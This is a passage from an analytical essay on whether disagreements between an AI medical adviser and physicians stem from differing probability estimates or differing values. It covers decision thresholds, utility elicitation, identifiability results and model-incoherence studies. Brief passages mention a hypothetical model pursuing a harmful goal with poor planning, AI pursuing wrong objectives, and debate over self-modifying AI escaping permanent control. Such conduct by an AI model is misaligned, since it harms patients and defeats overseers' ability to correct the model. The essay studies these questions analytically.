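Suppose the disease is a blood clot that seriously injures 25% of untreated patients, and a drug prevents 80% of those injuries but causes a serious bleed in 2% of the people who take it. Someone who considers a bleed as bad as an injury from the clot has $v = 1$ and a threshold of 0.02/(0.8 × 0.25), or 0.10. Someone who considers a bleed two and a half times as bad has a threshold of 0.25. Someone who considers them equally bad but believes the drug causes bleeds in 5% of patients also has a threshold of 0.25. A difference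 between two people's thresholds is therefore a difference in values only if they agree on what the treatment does.

They also have to agree on what $p$ is the probability of. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors often define a disease by the very event that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as another clot in a patient who has already had one. An analyst who uses that event to define both the probability and the utilities counts it twice. Their remedy is to treat the underlying condition as certain and ask how likely the event is without treatment. With the numbers above and $v = 1$, the threshold for the event is $h/r$, or 2.5%. This reflects the same attitude as before, since a 10% chance of a disease that injures a quarter of patients is a 2.5% chance of injury. A model that reports a 10% threshold for the disease and a surgeon who reports a 2.5% threshold for the event could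 therefore agree completely.

Physicians sometimes find it easier to say how many patients they would treat to prevent one bad event. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues convert that number into a threshold. Someone who would treat at most 50 people with this drug to prevent one injury should give it only to patients whose risk is above 1/(50 × 0.8), which is again 2.5%. The limit of 50 comes from clinicians' and patients' values.

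### Three patients

Suppose an AI model and a physician agree on all of the drug's effects, so their thresholds can differ only because of their values. They advise on three patients, Anna, Ben and Clara, each of whom may have a clot. For all three, the AI recommends the drug and the physician doesn't.

The AI and the physician both put Anna's probability of a clot at 0.15, but the AI's threshold is 0.10 and the physician's is 0.25, so they disagree in attitude. More evidence about the clot might lead them to give the same advice by moving the probability above 0.25 or below 0.10, but their weightings would still differ as much as before.

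For Ben, the AI puts the probability at 0.30 and has a threshold of 0.10, while the physician puts it at 0.15 and has a threshold of 0.20. For Clara, the AI's probability and threshold are 0.30 and 0.20, and the physician's are 0.10 and 0.40. In both cases, they differ in belief and in attitude. We can find out which difference causes the conflicting advice by combining one party's probability with the other's threshold.

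| Patient | AI's probability, AI's threshold | Physician's probability, AI's threshold | AI's probability, physician's threshold | Physician's probability, physician's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | treat | treat | don't treat | don't treat |
| Ben | treat | treat | treat | don't treat |
| Clara | treat | don't treat | don't treat | don't treat |

Suppose the hospital decides that the AI overestimates the chance that Ben has a clot, and corrects its estimate to 0.15. The AI still recommends the drug, because 0.15 is above its threshold of 0.10. If the hospital instead corrects only the threshold, to 0.20, the AI still recommends the drug, because its estimate of 0.30 is above the new threshold. Either difference from the physician's numbers is enough on its own to change the recommendation, so correcting only one leaves the AI and the physician in disagreement. An engineer who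 fixed the estimate and saw no change in the advice might wrongly conclude that the estimate had never been a problem.

In Clara's case, correcting either the AI's estimate or its threshold to match the physician's would end the disagreement over treatment. With the physician's estimate of 0.10, the AI would fall below its own threshold of 0.20. With the physician's threshold of 0.40, it would not treat at its own estimate of 0.30. The two recommendations diverge only because the AI and the physician differ on both. An engineer who corrected the estimate could therefore say the dispute was factual, and a colleague who corrected the threshold could say with equal justification that it was about values.

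These verdicts assume that the AI is the one to be corrected. If the physician instead adopts the AI's estimate for Ben, he changes his mind, because 0.30 is above his threshold of 0.20. He also changes his mind if he keeps his own estimate and adopts the AI's threshold. So either correction to the physician would end the divergence over Ben, though neither correction to the AI would. The reverse is true for Clara, since the physician would still oppose the drug after adopting either of the AI's numbers. Whether one difference or both must be removed therefore depends on who is expected to change, which can't be determined from the four numbers.

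We can split the size of the gap between the AI and the physician into a part that comes from beliefs and a part that comes from values. The strength of the case for treating is the expected good, $pB$, divided by the expected harm, $(1-p)C$. For Ben, this ratio is about 3.9 on the AI's numbers and 0.7 on the physician's, so the AI's case for treatment is about 5.5 times as strong. The different probabilities contribute a factor of 2.4 and the different thresholds a factor of 2.25, which multiply to give the whole gap. But a patient either gets the drug or doesn't, so the question of whether belief or value made them disagree about treating Ben may have no answer, even though we know every number.

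### Asking people for their utilities

In practice, nobody knows every number. In the operation example, somebody would have to ask the patient whether three months of pain is as bad as losing half a year or a year and a half. Yu and colleagues describe three common ways to ask.

The simplest method is a rating scale, on which she scores each state of health between death and perfect health. This is quick, but she doesn't have to give anything up for a better score, and the question involves no uncertainty.

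In a time trade-off, the interviewer asks how much time in good health she would accept in place of a longer time in a worse state. If six healthy years would be as good to her as ten years with chronic pain, then life with that pain has a utility of 6/10, or 0.6.

In a standard gamble, she chooses between ten years with chronic pain for certain and a gamble that gives her ten healthy years with probability $q$ and kills her with probability $1-q$. The interviewer changes $q$ until she has no preference. If death has a utility of 0 and healthy life a utility of 1, the gamble's expected utility is $q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0 = q$. Since she is indifferent, the utility of life with pain must also be $q$.

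These methods can give different answers for the same person, because each answer depends on something besides how bad the pain is. Somebody who is terrified of sudden death will refuse the gamble unless $q$ is close to 1, which makes life with chronic pain look almost as good as perfect health. In a time trade-off, somebody who cares little about the distant future will readily give up her last few years, which makes the same life look worse.

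The wording of the probabilities also affects people's choices. Yu and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and others on the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Participants found surgery more attractive when they were told the chance of living rather than the chance of dying. A 90% chance of living is the same as a 10% chance of dying, so a person who maximised expected utility would make the same choice under either description. The usual explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and give more weight to losses. Survival figures lead them to start from death and see each survivor as a gain, while mortality figures lead them to start from everyone being alive and see each death as a loss.

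The wording of the question can change the recommendation. If our patient's answer to one wording implies that the pain is as bad as losing nine months of good health, and her answer to another implies a year and a half, the analysis leads to opposite recommendations, because the break-even point is a year and a quarter. She may have had no settled view before anyone asked. GPT-4o's disappearing preferences between countries suggest that language models have a similar problem.

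Often, though, a rough answer is enough. If the pain counts for less than a year under every wording, the operation is the better choice and nobody needs the exact figure. *Net benefit*, a simple form of decision analysis, uses the same idea to evaluate prediction tools. It multiplies harms by an "exchange rate" to put them on the same scale as benefits, and *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* recommends plotting the result over a range of rates. In the threshold model, the natural exchange rate is $C/B$. A hospital could compare the AI's advice with the physicians' this way. If one had the higher net benefit at every rate a patient might reasonably hold, the hospital could choose it without first settling the dispute about values.

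Eliciting each patient's utilities is slow, so researchers often survey a sample of the population and apply the results to everyone. Some surveys ask people to choose between pairs of options and calculate utilities from the choices. Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to study language models. But any particular patient may differ from the average. Medical guidelines have the same weakness when they set one threshold for everybody. Weisenthal gives the example of a US guideline that recommends statins when a patient's risk of heart disease or stroke passes a cutoff such as 10%. A patient who particularly dreads muscle pain may do better to refuse at 12%, and a model that advised her to refuse would depart from the guideline without disputing what statins do.

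### The growth-hormone case

Yu and colleagues used a case from paediatrics to argue that models' answers contain values as well as facts. They begin with a version in which giving growth hormone is uncontroversial. The patient is an eight-year-old boy who is shorter than 97% of boys his age and makes very little of the hormone because of a mutation.

In the hard version, a 14-year-old boy has always been at the tenth percentile for height. His hormone level peaks at 8 nanograms per millilitre in a stimulation test, which is below the normal cutoff of 10 but above the 7 that many countries outside the US use. He has no known mutation that affects height, and his bones are not behind for his age. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections, with rare side effects and perhaps no extra height. A specialist might think the likely benefit too small to justify this, while the boy might think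 even a possible two centimetres is worth it. Yu and colleagues attribute some of the controversy to the diagnostic cutoff, and at least as much to how different parties weigh risk against benefit.

OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the case differently depending on whether it was told to respond as the treating physician, the insurance company or the boy's parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended treatment when answering as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientific rationale for denying it as an insurer. The magazine comments that the facts and the patient stayed the same and only the frame of reference changed.

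That is true of the facts in the prompt, but GPT-4's estimates could have changed along with its weightings. An insurer who counts the price of the drug has a larger $C$ and so a higher threshold. But an insurer who cites weak evidence for extra height is also giving a lower estimate of the benefit. The experiment didn't collect a probability from GPT-4 in each role, so it can't separate changes in estimates from changes in weightings. It does show that changing the role was enough to reverse the recommendation. Some of the variation might have been noise, since Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, found in a separate triage exercise that GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself on repeated questions. But noise probably isn't the main explanation, because one would expect a physician to treat and an insurer to refuse.

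GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later tests have varied the inputs more carefully. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) varies the patient's stated preferences and measures how far the recommendation moves. A hospital would want some movement, because a model is substituting its own weighting for the patient's if it gives the same advice to someone who dreads aggressive treatment and someone who wants it. The paper also proposes labels disclosing each system's default values, with separate entries for values about allocating resources and about the individual patient's care. GPT-4's insurer and physician differed roughly along those lines.

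Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, tried to hold the medical facts fixed while varying eight demographic and social attributes. They had a GPT-5 model choose between two patients 30,618 times, keeping medical need, prognosis and expected benefit constant. A systematic preference for some patients therefore can't come from the stated medical facts. It could still come from an assumption about unstated facts, for instance if the model treated a patient's social position as evidence about whether he would take his medicine.

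*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Brownstein, Balicer and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a panel of US physicians on cases where values conflict. The models often acknowledged values on both sides, yet they gave highly consistent decisions when asked again, even on cases that sharply divided the physicians. Most models' priorities fell within the range of the panel's. That is reassuring about each model individually, but less so about a hospital that uses one model for everyone. Suppose the hospital's physicians have treatment thresholds between 0.10 and 0.40, and a patient's probability of disease is 0.25. Some physicians would treat and others wouldn't, so a patient who disliked the first answer might get a different one from another physician. A model with a threshold of 0.20 would recommend treatment every time.

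### Separating the roles in Denver

All these tests start with a finished recommendation and try to split it into probabilities and values. In a study published in 1976, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead had different people supply the facts and the values from the start. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes the study.

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. The police chief argued that hollow-points were better at stopping a person from shooting back and less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets under another name and caused far worse injuries. Denver Public Library holds a proposed ban, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition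 by Denver Police* (1974). Both sides found ballistics experts to support them. Because everyone argued for or against particular bullets, politicians were judging ballistics and ballistics experts were judging what the police should be trying to achieve, both as amateurs.

Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them in a bullet, rather than which bullet they wanted. The policymakers cared about the chance that a person hit in the torso couldn't return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three dimensions, but only the policymakers were to decide how much each dimension should count. They couldn't agree, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. Hammond and Adelman combined the weights with the experts' ratings and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than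 the one the police were using, with less risk of injury and less threat to bystanders. It was also less likely to injure than the hollow-point the chief had recommended. The City Council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

Much of the success came from discovering that a bullet could stop people better without injuring them worse. Both sides had argued as though this were impossible. The ratings showed that stopping power depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and danger to bystanders depended mostly on how deeply the bullet penetrated. The new bullet was better than the old one on all three counts, so no way of weighting them favored the old one.

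The equal weights were less neutral than they sound, because serious injury and harm to bystanders rose and fell together almost perfectly from bullet to bullet. Giving each criterion a third of the weight therefore gave penetration about two thirds and stopping power only one third. A police chief might reasonably have objected that this was a value judgment in favour of his opponents, made by two psychologists because the people responsible had failed to make one.

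How much such an objection matters depends on which options are left. Dawes argues that the exact weights in a formula often make little difference, because different weightings produce similar rankings. If two qualities are unrelated, a score that counts one of them double correlates at 0.80 with a score that counts the other double. But he adds that this holds generally only when a high score on one quality doesn't tend to go with a low score on another. In Denver, all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet when judged on both stopping power and harm. Among those eight, any bullet that stopped people better also did more harm, so the choice depended on the weights.

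Our hospital could copy the arrangement by having the model and the surgeons estimate survival and pain, and letting the patient decide how much weight to give each. Better estimates may reveal a treatment that is both safer and less painful, and then the dispute about values wouldn't need to be settled. If the only choices left are a longer life with more pain and a shorter one with less, the patient will still have to decide which she prefers, even with better estimates.

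## Can beliefs and values be inferred from an AI's recommendations alone?

In Denver, one group supplied the facts and another was supposed to supply the values, but a hospital that buys an AI model usually gets only a finished recommendation. Even a large collection of recommendations may not reveal the probabilities and utilities behind them. Economists and computer scientists have tried to infer people's beliefs and values from their choices, and found that different pairs of beliefs and values can explain exactly the same choices. Beliefs and values are therefore not "identifiable" from choices alone.

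### One recommendation, two explanations

We can rewrite the threshold rule for treating a patient, $pB > (1-p)C$, as

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{B}{C} > 1.$$

The first factor is the odds that the patient is ill, and the second, $B/C$, is the ratio of the benefit of treating a sick patient to the harm of treating a well one. We again assume that everyone agrees about what the drug does, so $B/C$ reflects only values.

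Two AI models both recommend the drug for a patient, Dora. Model X puts her chance of being ill at 0.2, which is odds of 0.25, and has a $B/C$ of 6, so the product of the odds and $B/C$ is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. Model Y puts her chance at 0.6, which is odds of 1.5, and has a $B/C$ of 1, so its product is also 1.5. X's numbers fit a party that thinks Dora is probably well but considers missing the disease six times as bad as treating her needlessly, while Y's fit one that thinks she is probably ill and considers the two mistakes equally bad.

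Dora's physician puts her chance at 0.2, or odds of 0.25, and has a $B/C$ of 1. Multiplying the odds by $B/C$ gives 0.25, so he wouldn't treat her. He disagrees with X only in attitude and with Y only in belief, but X and Y give him the same advice.

By varying the stakes, the physician can learn that each model's product is 1.5, but he can't learn its factors. Suppose he asks both models about a drug that does twice as much harm to well patients and the same good to sick ones. Both products fall to 0.75, and both models advise against it. If the harm rises by only 40%, both products are about 1.07 and both models still recommend treatment. Both switch when the harm has risen by half.

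### Utilities that depend on the state of the world

The same trick works for any number of options and possible states of the world. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$, and let $u(s,a)$ be the utility of choosing option $a$ if $s$ turns out to be the true state. Pick any positive number $k(s)$ for each state, and let $K$ be the sum of $k(s)p(s)$ over all the states. Now define new probabilities and utilities:

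$$q(s) = \frac{k(s)\,p(s)}{K}, \qquad v(s,a) = \frac{u(s,a)}{k(s)}.$$

Dividing by $K$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we calculate expected utility, each $k(s)$ cancels:

$$\sum_s q(s)\,v(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a).$$

Every option's expected utility changes by the same factor, so the options keep their order. This includes options that nobody has thought of yet.

To turn X into Y, let $k$ be 6 if Dora is ill and 1 if she is well. Multiplying the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 by $k$ gives 1.2 and 0.8, and dividing these by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing by $k$ lowers the benefit of treating her if she is ill from 6 to 1 and leaves the harm if she is well at 1. Treatment beats no treatment by 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 on X's numbers and by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 on Y's, half as much.

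The construction allows the same thing to be worth more in one state than in another, which economists call state-dependent utility. Insurance economists, for example, commonly assume that money is worth more or less to people depending on their health.

Anyone who wants to infer beliefs from bets faces a problem. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's probabilities from choices that satisfy certain postulates. The economist Robert Aumann objected in a private letter, later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops Aumann's example. Mrs. Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she asks a decision theorist to find out what he thinks her chances are by offering him bets.

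Suppose Mr. Smith thinks she is as likely to live as to die, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. He will then be indifferent between winning $100 if she lives and $200 if she dies. A decision theorist who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way will conclude that he gives her a two-thirds chance of survival.

Savage's postulates can catch some cases of this sort. The fourth requires, roughly, that the size of the prize not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on. Baccelli describes a version of Mr. Smith who would become more cautious about money as a widower, so that $x$ dollars would be worth only $\sqrt{x}$ to him. He again thinks his wife's chances are even. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on some form of her survival that he considers only 10% likely (perhaps a recovery without complications) than on her death, because 0.1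 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. These bets violate the postulate, so the decision theorist at least knows that something is wrong.

But a husband for whom money would be worth half as much if his wife died satisfies all of Savage's postulates. He bets exactly like a man who values money equally in both cases and thinks his wife has a two-thirds chance of surviving. Savage further assumes that a given consequence has the same utility in every state. This assumption hides the problem, and no bet can test it.

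Savage replied to Aumann that we can describe consequences more fully, so that $100 with a living wife and $100 as a widower count as different consequences. Mr. Smith may then have to rank impossible combinations, such as having his wife alive in the state where the operation killed her. Savage accepted such oddities, and was even prepared to say that he wouldn't mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation.

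Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the probabilities inferred from a person's preferences can depend on the choice of currency. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if the government wins an election and 150 if it loses, and a trader is indifferent between a prize of one dollar if it wins and one dollar if it loses. If dollars are worth the same to her either way, she gives the government a 50% chance. If yen are worth the same to her either way, she gives it a 60% chance, because she is indifferent between 100 yen if it wins and 150 if it loses.

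In a more extreme example from Baccelli, an election expert believes a certain candidate will win, but she would find his victory so disastrous that she wouldn't care about any money she received afterwards. She therefore won't pay anything to bet on him, which makes it look as if she thinks he has no chance.

Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* gives axioms for preferences that depend on events in this way. The resulting probabilities aren't unique, so Karni and Schmeidler have to argue separately for selecting one set. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, such as what a person would prefer in purely hypothetical situations.

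How much weight an AI model gives an outcome may depend on the state of the world, such as whether a patient has cancer. If its training penalised missed cancers more heavily than needless biopsies, its recommendations could look like those of a model that overestimates the probability of cancer.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

X and Y at least maximise expected utility, which real people and AI models often fail to do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer can infer about an agent without assuming that it chooses well.

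They model an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents the agent's goal by scoring how good each action is in each situation. The planner turns that goal into a policy, a complete rule for what the agent does. The planner includes everything that comes between wanting and acting, such as biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to infer the reward function and the planner.

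Their first theorem is that any goal is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the goal and produces that policy. They then construct several less obvious pairs of planners and reward functions. In one, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else. This agent is perfectly rational because each of its actions earns the highest available reward.

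Reversing both an AI's goal and its planning can also leave its recommendations unchanged. Suppose a model always recommends the treatment that gives patients the most healthy years. Its goal may be for patients to live long, and it always picks the best means, or its goal may be for them to die early, and it always picks the worst. Both descriptions imply the same advice for every possible patient, so further testing can't show which is correct. The difference matters because the two descriptions predict different results if somebody improved the model's planning without changing its goal.

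Preferring the simpler explanation does little to rule out the silly pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a goal. Any pair that explains the policy can be run to produce it, and a few more instructions turn the policy into one of the silly pairs. The silly pairs are therefore hardly longer than the shortest explanation, and reversing a sensible pair adds only two minus signs.

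They also conjecture that the sensible pair, the one people would recognise as describing the agent's real goals and mistakes, is considerably longer. It has to specify which choices are errors and by how much. In one experiment, thinking about an arbitrary number changed the prices people then offered for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to capture this difference. People also don't always agree about what counts as an error. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

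Critics point out that this doesn't establish the conjecture. A sensible pair may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, if brains really use something like goals and plans. They add that a similar argument would undermine physics. We could describe the universe's history as the product of simple laws and a starting state, or put the entire history into the "starting state" and have laws that do nothing. Yet few people conclude that physicists can't discover laws by looking for simple ones. The objection seems right about the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the reversed pair, because a preference for short programs gives almost no reason to choose between two that differ by a couple of minus signs.

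People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They argue that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Nobody at the hospital will seriously consider that the model is trying to poison patients but has terrible judgment, and they are right not to. But the staff still need assumptions to interpret the model's departures from the surgeons. They will read a divergence as a difference in values if they assume that the model's medical estimates are as good as the surgeons', and as a factual mistake if they assume that it shares the surgeons' values.

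### When the observer knows how the agent chooses

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and most research on it assumes a particular planner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even with the right planner, several reward functions can fit an unlimited amount of data equally well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. Researchers can reduce other kinds by watching the agent in several environments.

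Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what remains ambiguous under the standard planners, and how far an agent can depart from them before the inferences go wrong. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which assuming the wrong planner led to large errors about the reward, though the errors shrank as the assumed planner became more realistic. Most methods also assume that an agent discounts the future at a constant rate, whereas people tend to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to such agents. A hospital that assumed a constant rate might misjudge the weight its model gives to survival twenty years from now.

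One of the standard planners is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that it chooses better options more often but not always. This seems promising for language models, because they often give different answers to the same question. If $\Delta$ is the amount by which treatment beats no treatment in expected utility, the agent treats with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how sensitive it is to differences in utility. The frequency of a recommendation therefore shows how strongly the agent prefers it, as well as which option it prefers.

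It still doesn't distinguish X from Y. For Dora, $\Delta$ is 0.4 on X's numbers and 0.2 on Y's. If $\beta$ is 5 for X and 10 for Y, both models recommend treatment 88% of the time. Their recommendation rates match in other decisions too, because Y's expected utilities are half of X's for every option.

### Bias and variance in models' errors

Asking an AI the same question repeatedly can at least show whether it consistently departs from expert opinion. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this method to examine whether AI models err in a consistent direction or unpredictably. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all released in 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The researchers generally collected at least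 30 answers to each question, changing the random seed each time. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt.

They divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence".

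Two models could each score 70% on a yes-or-no exam that they take many times. One always gets the same 30% of questions wrong, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The other has a 70% chance of getting each question right on any attempt. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, its average is 0.7, so its squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Its incoherence is its variance divided by its total error, 0.21/0.30, or 0.7.

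Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. This could be partly because harder questions need more reasoning, so they also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were still more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but this trend was noisy.

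Averaging several answers reduces variance. The researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, drawn from 320 answers per question, and found that variance fell in proportion to group size while bias stayed the same.

The researchers conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures are less likely to reflect the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements of variance support this, at least for these models. But they treat bias as the sign of a wrong objective, and a steady bias may just as well come from a false belief. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question thirty times has probably learned something false about chemistry.

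The formula doesn't distinguish a mistaken belief from a difference in values. In the operation example, one model might advise against operating every time because it underestimates the chance of survival, and another because it gives more weight to the pain. If the surgeons' recommendation is the target, both models have the maximum bias and no variance.

Hägele and colleagues point out that bias exists only relative to a target, and they chose tasks with clear targets. In a dispute with experts, taking the experts' conclusion as the target would count any steady divergence as bias, even if the model were right. The researchers also distinguish between a model departing from its training objective and the objective departing from what the developers intended. This distinction doesn't separate beliefs from values either. If developers unwittingly train a model on outdated survival figures,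 the flaw in the training objective will give the model a false belief.

The hospital should still ask its model the same question many times before looking for a deeper explanation. If the answers split evenly, there is no steady recommendation for the surgeons to disagree with. The model's estimates and weightings may still be stable but leave the two options so close that a little noise decides the answer. In that case, the answers should become consistent when the hospital changes the description so that the patient is clearly healthier or sicker.

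### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

To separate X from Y, the hospital can state a probability in the question. Suppose it tells both models that a reliable test gives Dora a 30% chance of being ill. X's threshold is 1/(6 + 1), or about 14%, so it should recommend treatment. Y's threshold is 50%, so it shouldn't. The hospital can find each model's threshold, and therefore its $B/C$, by varying the stated probability until the recommendation changes. It already knows from varying the stakes that the product of $B/C$ and the odds that Dora is ill is 1.5 for each model, so it can calculate the odds each model assigned in the original case.

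This is a hypothetical preference of the kind Baccelli thinks we need. It relies on the model accepting the stated figure. A model that doubts the test and lowers the figure from 30% to 10% will seem more reluctant to treat than it is.

The hospital can also just ask for a probability. If X answers 0.2 and recommends treatment, its $B/C$ must be above 4. If Y answers 0.6, we learn only that its $B/C$ is above two thirds. The danger is that the number a model states may not be the one that drives its recommendations. Economists have a similar worry about people, and Baccelli notes that they infer beliefs from preferences partly to find the beliefs people are ready to act on. The hospital can check by combining each model's stated probabilities with its threshold and seeing whether they predict its advice about new patients. (The reasons the model gives are further evidence, with problems of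 their own.)

Scoring forecasts is meant to give a forecaster a reason to be honest. Under the Brier rule, someone who forecasts a probability $f$ pays a penalty of $(1-f)^2$ if the event happens and $f^2$ if it doesn't. If she thinks the true probability is $p$, her expected penalty is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2,$$

which is lowest when $f = p$. But this assumes that she minds a penalty equally in both cases. If she minds it $k$ times as much when the patient is ill, her best forecast is

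$$f = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 6$, she should forecast 0.6. This is the same calculation that turned X into Y, so scoring alone doesn't remove the problem of state-dependent utility.

The penalty works better when developers apply it in training, because they decide how much each kind of error counts. A reward offered only in the prompt may have little effect, as Zhou and Ackerman found when they offered models rewards for good writing.

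Scoring Y's forecasts also lets the hospital correct them without knowing why they are wrong. If only 20% of the patients to whom Y gives a 60% chance of being ill turn out to be ill, its forecasts are too high, whether because of a false belief or a habit of exaggerating danger. If Y's advice matches the physician's after the correction, the forecasts were at least part of the disagreement. If it doesn't, the hospital can look at the weighting, or at whether Y was using those forecasts at all.

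Researchers can examine an AI model's internal activity in ways that they can't yet examine a surgeon's. One method is to train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts some quantity from that activity. Gilg and colleagues' direction for task preferences is an example, and researchers could look for a similar direction that tracks the chance of illness. Finding one would show only that the network contains the information, so they would also need to change the activity along that direction and observe the effect. If the direction represents an estimate of illness, increasing it should make the model more likely to recommend treating Dora and raise its forecast that a scan will find a clot. If it represents the importance of not missing a clot, the advice should change but the forecast should stay the same.

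This test assumes that the forecast expresses what the model believes. In a forum discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of a human brain would solve the problem. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the brain. A language model would pose the same problem. Researchers can record every number in the network, but they still have to decide which count as its estimate of Dora's illness and which count as the weight it gives to not missing that illness.

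## Do the arguments each side gives show where they part?

The reasons the surgeons and the model give can also show where they disagree. If the model writes that too few patients survive the operation and a surgeon replies that most do, they disagree about a fact, and we can tell this without inspecting the network. Researchers have sorted thousands of arguments this way, but all of them were made by humans.

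*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI. The podcast consists of long interviews, many of them with scientists and heads of technology companies. The disputes were all between people, but AI models did most of the analysis. A DeepSeek model and a Claude model carried out each task independently, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and decided on the final version.

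### From interviews to conflicting premises

The models first summarised each guest's views on AI's risks and effects, using 491 episodes released between 2018 and 2026. They then listed each guest's conclusions and the chain of premises behind each one. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, typically with five premises each.

The models labelled each premise as a statement of current or past fact, a forecast, a claim that one thing causes or prevents another, a definition, or an evaluation of something as good or bad. Forecasts and causal claims are factual premises in the broad sense, since evidence can bear on them, so only evaluations are value premises.

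Next, the models paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, even if the two had never met. For each pair, they checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they searched the two chains for incompatible premises about the same thing and recorded the type of each conflict.

The models labeled a conflict "derivative" if it would disappear once the speakers had reconciled a different one, and a "root" if it wouldn't. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, expects AI to reach superhuman ability gradually, so engineers can add safeguards as they go. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves, which he thinks will make permanent control impossible. The models labeled this disagreement a root. Four other conflicts depended on it, including one over whether step-by-step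 safeguards can work at all. The models identified two more roots, over whether good AIs could stop rogue ones and whether the history of technological countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that leaves no second chance.

### What the guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues compared debates about whether AI threatens human existence, how it will affect jobs, and how it will affect human relationships. For each type of premise, the table gives its average share of the root conflicts, with its share of all premises in brackets. If conflicts were equally likely to arise over any premise, the two figures would be about the same.

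| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current or past fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |

About 85% of the roots of disagreement on existential risk are factual in the broad sense, compared with 93% on jobs and 60% on relationships. The guests spent much of their time stating current facts but seldom disagreed about them, and disagreed more often about what AI will do and why.

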